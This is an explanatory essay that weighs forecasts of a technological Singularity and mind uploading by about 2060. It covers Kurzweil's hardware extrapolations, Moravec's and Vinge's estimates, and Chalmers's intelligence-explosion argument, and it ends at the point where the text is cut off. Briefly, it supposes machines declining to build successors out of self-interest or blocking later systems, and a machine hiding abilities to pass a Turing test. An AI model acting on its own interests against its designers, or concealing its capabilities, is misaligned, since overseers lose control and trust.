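# The Singularity and mind uploading by about 2060: the forecasts and the case for and against an explosive growth of intelligence

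## What is being forecast, and what do the terms mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to follow or predict. Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for moving a person's mind to a computer by building and running a working model of the person's brain. Forecasts often pair the two because several of the same writers proposed both, and because both ideas rely on the long improvement in computers.

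The Singularity's usual date, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. "About 2060" for uploading matches a statistical model by Anders Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, which gives even odds of a working brain emulation before 2059, if one ever arrives, according to the passage that Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes from it. (Forecasters call such an even-odds date the median.)

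Anyone who expects the Singularity and uploading by 2060 is making three claims. The first is that computing and other technologies will keep improving exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. The second is that some system will then reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), matching people across most intellectual work, and its successors will become far more intelligent. The transition from AGI to far greater intelligence is called "takeoff", whether it lasts days or decades. The third claim is that people will copy human minds into computers by about the middle of the century.

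Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. Chips could keep getting cheaper for decades without anyone learning how to build a machine that improves itself. A takeoff could come from better software running on hardware that had stopped improving. Neuroscientists could emulate a brain even if AI research had stalled, and AI could advance quickly while the brain remained unmapped. The claims are still linked, because an emulated brain would itself be a machine intelligence and a takeoff might speed up neuroscience. But each link needs its own argument, and evidence that chips are improving is not by itself evidence about brains.

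### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) introduced the word "singularity" in print in this context, in his obituary *John von Neumann*. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. These made humanity seem to be approaching "some essential singularity", he wrote, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and does not concern intelligent machines, and it is unclear from the wording which of the two men used the term. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite.

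The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before the end of the twentieth century.

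Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used hardware trends to forecast when computers would match the brain, and proposed that people could join the machines by uploading their minds. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, starts from the retina, the best understood large piece of the nervous system. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that pace, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty, or around 2029. The compromise factor is a guess,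 and the estimate covers only raw speed. Moravec treated software as a separate problem and hoped that robotics would solve it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the term popular. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first printed attempt at the subject. Later writers cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity.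 Without it, he thought, faster progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then find chip design too complex to automate, so hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. There would be some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

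### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s writers were using "Singularity" for different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and found three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already distinguished the same three groups and given each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

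Accelerating change is Kurzweil's sense of "Singularity". Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. The best-known version is Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to make the next.

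Vinge's sense of "singularity" is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future will become different in kind once something smarter takes over. The strong form holds that people can predict nothing beyond that point, because they would have to be as smart as the thing they were predicting, just as a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

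The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that machine intelligence rises far past the human level before it reaches physical limits. Many philosophers now use "singularity" to mean only the intelligence explosion, as Chalmers does from the first paragraph of *The Singularity*.

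Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This prediction contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which holds that nobody can say anything about 2099. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which implies that once machines did the engineering, progress would be much faster than a curve fitted to the work of human engineers would predict.

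The conflict arises only when a forecaster extrapolates past the moment at which machines overtake people. A forecaster can use a hardware trend to date that moment and then stop, as Vinge did. His window of 2005 to 2030 rests largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. But nobody can consistently treat 2045 as a point on a smooth curve, a limit beyond which prediction is impossible, and the middle of a chain reaction all at once. It is clearer to use "Singularity" for the whole period of change and "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop that might cause it.

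### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating" can describe several different curves, and disagreements about whether progress will grow explosively or level off depend on which curve somebody has in mind. In what follows, *x* is the quantity that grows, such as computing power per dollar or the stock of useful knowledge, *x*₀ is its starting value, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast it is growing at a given moment.

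Exponential growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *gx*. The quantity *x* grows at a speed proportional to its size, so its percentage growth rate *g* is constant and every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/*g*. At 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Dividing both sides by *x* gives a percentage growth rate of *kx*, which rises as *x* rises. The solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), so *x* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), when the denominator reaches zero. For example, if *x* starts at 1 and initially grows at 7% a year, the first doubling takes 7.1 years, the second 3.6 and the third 1.8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 14.3 years.

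Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows d*x*/d*t* = *gx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is a ceiling. While *x* is much smaller than *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms when *x* reaches half of *K*. It then slows, and *x* approaches *K* without crossing it.

Here are the three with the same start, *x* = 1, and an initial growth rate of 7% a year (a hair less for the logistic curve), with the ceiling at 100:

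| Growth | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.0 | 2.7 | 33 | 1,097 |
| Hyperbolic | 3.3 | 50 | no value: infinite at year 14.3 | no value |
| Logistic | 2.0 | 2.6 | 25 | 92 |

Only the hyperbolic curve contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table also shows why arguments from past data are hard to settle. With ordinary measurement noise, the exponential and logistic curves are indistinguishable for more than a decade, but by year 100 they differ by a factor of twelve.

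In the general form of the hyperbolic equation, d*x*/d*t* = *gx*^φ, any exponent φ above 1 produces infinity at a finite date, as Sandberg explains in his overview, so the exponent doesn't have to be 2. The date depends heavily on the exponent. With the same start as in the table, it is about 143 years away when φ is 1.1, compared with 14.3 years when φ is 2. Growth can also be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. Kurzweil's own equations, in Sandberg's restatement, give a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but the quantity stays finite at every date.

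Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of "singularity" but says that few, if any, writers find it plausible. He treats an infinity in a growth equation as a sign that the equation no longer applies, much as physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity. For example, several researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population. The curve fit well over a long stretch of history, but population departed from it after 1970. The objection that nothing physical can become infinite is therefore true, but it doesn't apply to most people who forecast a singularity.

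An exponential curve has no special point, because it looks the same at every date apart from scale. Someone who forecasts a Singularity from exponential growth alone must therefore pick a threshold, such as the computing power of one human brain or of all human brains. The forecast date is only as well justified as the choice of threshold.

### Emulation, uploading and two things that resemble them

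Whole brain emulation means a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Sandberg describes scanning the brain automatically, decoding its circuitry, and building a runnable simulation whose functions correspond one to one with those of the real brain. The simulation would control a real or virtual body. It would be built partly from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, but it would also need rules for how each neuron and each connection behaves.

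Definitions of success differ, which affects any forecast date. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Jeff Alstott (2014) defines it as a replication of human brain dynamics that reproduces human behavior, which outside observers could in principle check. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) sets a more demanding standard, a model of the entire brain with thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact. Observers can test skills and memories, but no behavioral test obviously settles whether the feelings were preserved.

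Mind uploading means emulating a person and claiming that the person's mind now runs on the computer. Even if the emulation were flawless, a philosopher could still deny that anyone had been uploaded.

Moravec designed his best-known scenario to make it awkward to deny that a person could survive uploading. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models it, and tunes the program until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. The patient can press a button that briefly lets the simulation take over from the tissue, and does so until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue it replaced, and moves down to the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and the patient, in Moravec's telling, has never lost a train of thought. Moravec allowed that faster,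 less gradual methods were conceivable. The scenario requires a complete understanding of how neural tissue works and instruments that nobody had in 1989. It also assumes that only the tissue's signals need to be matched.

A brain-computer interface records signals from a living brain, and sometimes sends signals in. It can let a paralyzed person move a cursor, for example. The brain still does the thinking, and the device holds no copy of it. Interfaces come up in discussions of the Singularity because both Vinge and Yudkowsky counted them among the ways of raising human intelligence above its present level.

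Chatbots trained on a particular person's letters, messages or diaries to imitate that person are even further from uploading. Their makers model only the text the person produced, without examining the brain, so anything the person never wrote down can only be a guess. Such a program may fool friends in a short exchange, and companies have used the language of uploading to market these products. Alstott's definition excludes even a good imitation, because it requires replicating the brain's dynamics as well as the behavior.

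## How does Kurzweil get from computing trends to 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil derives both dates from the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum, usually $1,000, will buy. He extrapolates the past growth of that number to find the year when it will match his estimate for a human brain. He expects human-level AI about a decade after that, in 2029, once programmers have the software. He puts the Singularity in 2045, when he expects the computers built that year to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

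### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases the projection on feedback, in which engineers use each generation of a technology to build the next. He gives an example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design. In a second feedback, people spend more on improving computing as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate itself rises.

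Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns this into equations. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. These give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplies the right-hand side by the resources spent on computing, which also grow exponentially, and gets a double exponential. He also considers hyperbolic growth, but finds the infinite knowledge it implies hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

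The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is the assumption that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, growth can slow even while the feedback continues. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised roughly this objection.

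Kurzweil accepts that every computing technology eventually reaches its limits, but argues that another then replaces it. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's Law describes only the fifth technology, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected the overall trend to continue with three-dimensional circuits built from molecules.

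Four replacements in a century are a small sample, and the equations don't guarantee that a successor will be ready on time. Critics also dispute how Kurzweil chose the points on his charts. Molecular circuits had not taken over by 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025) identifies the most recent record-holder in his data as Google's TPU v5e, a silicon chip specialized for AI. In 2005 Kurzweil had counted the gains from specialized chips as an addition to the trend, so part of the growth since then has come from gains he expected on top of it.

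He also grants that exponential growth must eventually end, as it did for the rabbits that overran Australia. But he puts the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer between 10⁴² and 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, far above anything his 2045 date requires. His estimate implies that physics permits such machines, but not that anyone can manufacture them at a falling price.

### How many calculations a brain performs

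To estimate the brain's capacity, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from parts of it that researchers had already imitated in software, and scales up. He uses three such parts:

- **The retina.** In a later version of Moravec's estimate, the retina's image processing takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this work, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. (In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec had multiplied by 10,000.)
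- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- **The cerebellum.** A simulation at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations per second for 10,000 neurons. At the same rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵.

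Kurzweil adopts 10¹⁶, or ten million billion, to leave a margin. In an earlier talk published by Edge, he used 20 million billion, based on 100 trillion connections each operating 200 times a second. His estimate hardly changed, although he used a different method to reach it.

He takes the agreement among the three results as a sign that they are about right. All three, however, are scaled up from regions that handle sensation or movement, on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs as much computing per gram or per neuron. They also estimate the computing needed for functional simulation, which reproduces what a region accomplishes without modeling every neuron. Reproducing the neurons themselves would take far more computing, which matters for uploading.

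### From the hardware to 2029

In 2005 a personal computer performed more than 10⁹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ by 2025. He then moved that date forward to about 2020, because specialized chips might give a thousandfold improvement and idle computers on the Internet could supply another factor of 100 to 1,000. The appendix to the book gives 2023, from a formula that he fitted to twentieth-century machines:

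log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here *S* is calculations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 2.5 billion for the year 2000, 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10²⁶ for 2049.

Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, which puts human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. The price curve covers only hardware, so the extra decade for software is a separate judgment.

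Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999 and still holds to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024). When asked in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he said, "Both hardware and software are progressing exponentially." He expects a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than most versions of the test. He thinks a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine.

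He has also made a bolder claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. A machine could pass the test in text and still be unable to repair a sink, so a pass in 2029 would not prove this claim.

### From 2029 to 2045

For the Singularity, Kurzweil compares machines with all of humanity. In 2005 he assumed that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new computers would have a total capacity of 10²⁶ calculations per second. By this count, they would match the brains of everyone on Earth, taken as ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each.

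Kurzweil doesn't call that the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the computing capacity produced in a year would reach 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore set the date of the Singularity at 2045.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation and finds no clear reason why the change should come when machines exceed humanity by a factor of one billion rather than in the early 2030s, when they would already match it. The date therefore depends on the threshold Kurzweil chose, and a threshold of one million would have put it ten doublings earlier. AI Impacts also notes that he should count all the computers in use, not just those built in a year, though this probably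 makes little difference.

The calculation also requires faster growth than Kurzweil had observed. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. If specialized chips and idle computers raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, as he suggested they might, a doubling every eight months is enough. In 2005 he estimated the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking.

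The doubling time got longer. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. His formula had implied a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. Letters from Prometheus compares the levels instead of the gains and finds that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but on Kurzweil's own data it bought about a hundredth of that.

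Kurzweil's published series ends in 2023, so figures for later years are extrapolations. If the doubling time stays at sixteen months, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2025 and 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2026. It buys one brain's worth, 10¹⁶, around 2032, and 10¹⁹ in 2045. The 10²⁶ that Kurzweil used to define the Singularity would not arrive until the mid-2070s. Letters from Prometheus treats 10¹⁹ as the upper limit for 2045 and considers 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ much more likely.

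The 2024 book keeps the date but now describes the Singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". If everyone's intelligence grew a millionfold, so would humanity's total, which is a thousand times less than the billionfold expansion he forecast in 2005. According to Letters from Prometheus, Kurzweil no longer gives a numerical forecast for computing per dollar. The old hardware calculation therefore no longer supports 2045, and he has not published a similar one to replace it.

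### What a wrong estimate would cost

Kurzweil argues that his dates hardly depend on his estimate of how much computing a brain needs. If it needs 1,000 times more than he assumed, the hardware needs ten more doublings, since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, and at 18 months each these take 15 years. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates on his work, he says that computing per dollar has improved 75 quadrillion times since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, an average of about 18 months each.

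If the estimate is too low by a factor of *k* and the doubling time is *T*, the delay is *T* × log₂ *k*. Kurzweil's delay figures from 2005 are lower because he expected *T* to shrink.

| The brain needs more computing by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay by Kurzweil's 2005 figures | Delay at 16 months per doubling | Delay at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 years | 13 years | 15 years |
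| 1 million | 20 | 15 years | 27 years | 30 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 21 years | 40 years | 45 years |

Kurzweil is right that even a huge error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the hardware date by a limited number of years. An error in the doubling time shifts it more, because it affects every doubling still to come. This is why the date for reaching the 10²⁶ threshold slipped by about thirty years when the doubling time turned out to be sixteen months.

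Most of this problem doesn't apply to the 2029 date, because an AI company can spend far more than $1,000 on hardware. Kurzweil puts a Google Cloud A3 system in 2023 at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is 2,600 times his estimate for one brain, although an operation on an AI chip is not equivalent to a step in a neuron. By his measure, enough hardware for human-level AI existed by 2023, so the 2029 date depends on the software.

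### Whether software keeps pace

The philosopher David Chalmers made this objection in *The Singularity*. He thought the history of AI pointed to software as the main bottleneck, because researchers had yet to find the right algorithms. Faster computers let researchers test more candidate algorithms and run a good one sooner, but researchers still have to find it.

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. In 2005 he argued that researchers could take the algorithms from the brain, and that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. He said that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of brain data were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. His leading example was Watts's software, which could locate and identify sounds in real time.

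He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome takes up 800 million bytes, but most of it is redundant, and he estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million. That is too little to list every connection, so the genome must describe a few patterns that the growing brain repeats, such as the basic circuit of the cerebellum, which occurs billions of times.

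This argument limits the length of a newborn brain's description but not the time people will need to understand it, since even a short program can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil's evidence about scanning has a similar gap, because it shows resolution and data doubling, not understanding. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't establish that the software and hardware will arrive together.

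Later progress in AI supports Kurzweil's date but weakens his explanation for it. AI advanced quickly, but largely without the brain models that he expected by the mid-2020s. In the 2024 book he credits new algorithms and very large datasets, and he presents large language models such as GPT-4 as steps toward general intelligence. He still describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that he associates with abstract thought. But engineers trained these systems on data and didn't need brain scans to do it.

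### What he says about uploading

Uploading can't take such a shortcut, because it aims to reproduce a particular person. In 2005 Kurzweil accepted that this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by about 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal to get 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his figure for functional simulation. His memory estimate rises even more, from 10¹³ bits to 10¹⁸. On his 2005 formula, $1,000 would buy the processing power in about 2032, but at sixteen months per doubling it would take until 2045.

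Kurzweil expected the technology for uploading to exist by about 2040. Tiny robots in the bloodstream, which he calls nanobots, would scan the brain from inside in enough detail to upload it. But he expected most people to add artificial parts to their brains little by little, until the artificial portion did most of the thinking, rather than go through a single scan and transfer.

The gradual route is central to the 2024 book. Kurzweil predicts that during the 2030s, devices will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to remote computers, which will act as additional layers of neurons. Letters from Prometheus estimates that the link between brain and computer would need millions or tens of millions of channels. The artificial part of the mind would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045.

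Kurzweil expects brain copying to come slightly later than the first connections. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, a summary of the book, dates it to the early 2040s, when nanobots will be able to enter a living brain and copy the data that make up a person's memories and personality, so that people could keep backups. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes a wider window, the 2040s and 2050s, for rebuilding bodies and brains beyond their biological limits. Kurzweil also predicts "replicants", AI avatars with the appearance, memories and skills of people who have died. A replicant would be an imitation and not an upload unless somebody had scanned the person's brain before death.

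Unlike the programs in Moravec's surgical scenario, Kurzweil's remote neurons add new capacity, and they could work well without reproducing anything the old tissue does. A person might do nearly all their thinking on remote computers and still lose their childhood memories when the biological brain died. Cheaper computing and better language models would not preserve those memories, because somebody would still have to find out how the brain stores them and read them from the tissue.

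## Why might machine intelligence improve itself explosively?

Kurzweil's dates come from curves fitted to the work of human engineers, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion concerns what would happen if machines took over the engineering. Good (1959) made this argument in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said that once somebody built a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would "clearly occur". In his better-known paper of the mid-1960s, he changed "clearly" to "unquestionably" and added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

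Good's reasoning shows that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than any that people could design, but not how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to build. His premises fit an explosion, but they fit equally well a series of machines in which each is only slightly better than the last and takes longer to build.

Vinge built on Good's argument and gave a reason to expect machine intelligence to improve quickly. Natural selection tests changes by letting animals live or die, which takes generations. People can imagine the result of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge thought that machines able to run such mental trials far faster than brains do would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. His argument is an analogy with a single earlier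 jump in intelligence, and it gives no way to calculate the size of the next.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 as three premises and a conclusion, so that a critic has to say which premise is false. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning no war, ban or lack of interest stops capable designers from using their abilities. His time frames are loose, allowing centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step.

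Chalmers's opening premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. One argument is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to emulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

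Some philosophers, including John Searle, object that a program could reproduce a person's behavior without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

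The next premise is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after. Chalmers argues that the builders will probably have used an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter one, but Chalmers expects that emulations would at least help researchers find an extendible method. A critic could reject the premise by claiming that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that people's ability to build intelligent systems ends exactly at their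 own level, though either would be a remarkable coincidence.

The last premise is that AI above the human level will lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He applies Good's reasoning to each generation of machines. If every machine can design a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio, machines will reach any level of intelligence after enough generations. At 10% per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations.

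### The proportionality thesis

The fixed ratio depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it also becomes better, in the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. He thinks an opponent's most promising argument may be that this thesis is false, and later said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator on his article had concentrated on it. Thorstad (2024) did attack this part of the case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support.

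The thesis could fail through diminishing returns. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence lets the next generation gain only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is then more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but even if the series never ends, no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting level.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the "structural" obstacles, ways intelligence might fail to amplify itself. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers therefore suspects that a 10% gain in intelligence would lead to a gain of more than 10% at the next step.

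This reply is weak because it compares two people at one moment, when both face the same stock of undiscovered ideas. Returns could still diminish later, once designers have used up the easier ideas and even a designer better than Turing faces harder problems. Chalmers's fallback argument is stronger. Even if intelligence stalled after a limited gain, much faster machines could still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

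Chalmers has better answers to the other structural obstacles. Physics may limit intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought one species close to that limit. Designers might also get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse. He thinks this is unlikely because a mind can be varied in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a quite different design.

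Whether gains in intelligence are "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure them, and there is no natural scale. If intelligence rises by 10% per generation on one scale, the logarithm of that scale rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage. Chalmers avoids this problem by leaving intelligence out of the argument. He needs only some ability, such as programming, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have it.

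But then the explosion is in programming ability, which matters to people mostly if other abilities, such as doing science or settling conflicts, improve with it. Chalmers calls the possibility that they won't a correlation obstacle, and he doesn't say how large it is. He notes that the link can be indirect, because a superb designer who was bad at chemistry might still design a superb chemist.

The obstacle Chalmers takes most seriously is that the ability to build better machines might go unused. People might stop, or governments might prevent them. The machines themselves might decline to make successors, because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would not serve their interests. A supporter could answer that one system that greatly valued making successors would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if such a system came first, but existing machines might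 be able to block a later one.

### Faster minds and better minds

A machine can outperform its predecessor by thinking faster or by thinking better, and each kind of improvement could lead to more of the same kind. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued for a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in 1996. Suppose the speed of computers doubles with every two years of work by their designers, and that machines with human-level intelligence become the designers. After two years their speed would double, so the next two years' worth of work would take one calendar year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

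Chalmers supposes that each generation is 10% more intelligent as well as faster. After ten generations, which take nearly four years, the machines are about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. The tenth generation has only a day and a half to design its successor and put it into service. The arithmetic holds only if nothing but thinking takes time. Engineers also have to build factories, make chips and wait for test results, and a faster designer does not by itself speed up any of these.

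An explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence can each happen without the other. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter argued that if a simulated society and its simulated surroundings all sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. They would get through more history per calendar year without being any more intelligent. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

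For research, though, speed helps a great deal if the mind is already good enough. A scientist who could do a century's thinking in a year would transform her field, at least the parts that don't depend on slow experiments. Numbers can also help, since anyone who has one program can run many copies. Solomonoff also discussed this kind of growing population of artificial researchers. A takeoff might therefore begin with more and faster minds of ordinary quality. The more important question is whether they could then work out how to build better ones.

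### Why scarce software could make a takeoff abrupt

How many copies of the first human-level AI people could run on the day it is built depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument they find in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. It holds that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and that the software will follow within about two more, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the software will follow once hardware is cheap.

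*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a conference talk, gives evidence against that step. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but new algorithms had often helped more. Good algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must run one after another. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

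The two possibilities lead to different takeoffs:

- **Hardware arrives last.** The software is ready as soon as somebody can afford a big enough computer. The first human-level AI then takes up nearly all the hardware its makers have, with little left for more copies, and progress at first goes no faster than the growth of hardware.
- **Software arrives last.** Hardware goes on improving for years while researchers look for the right algorithm. When they find it, their computers can run many copies at once, or one copy much faster. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

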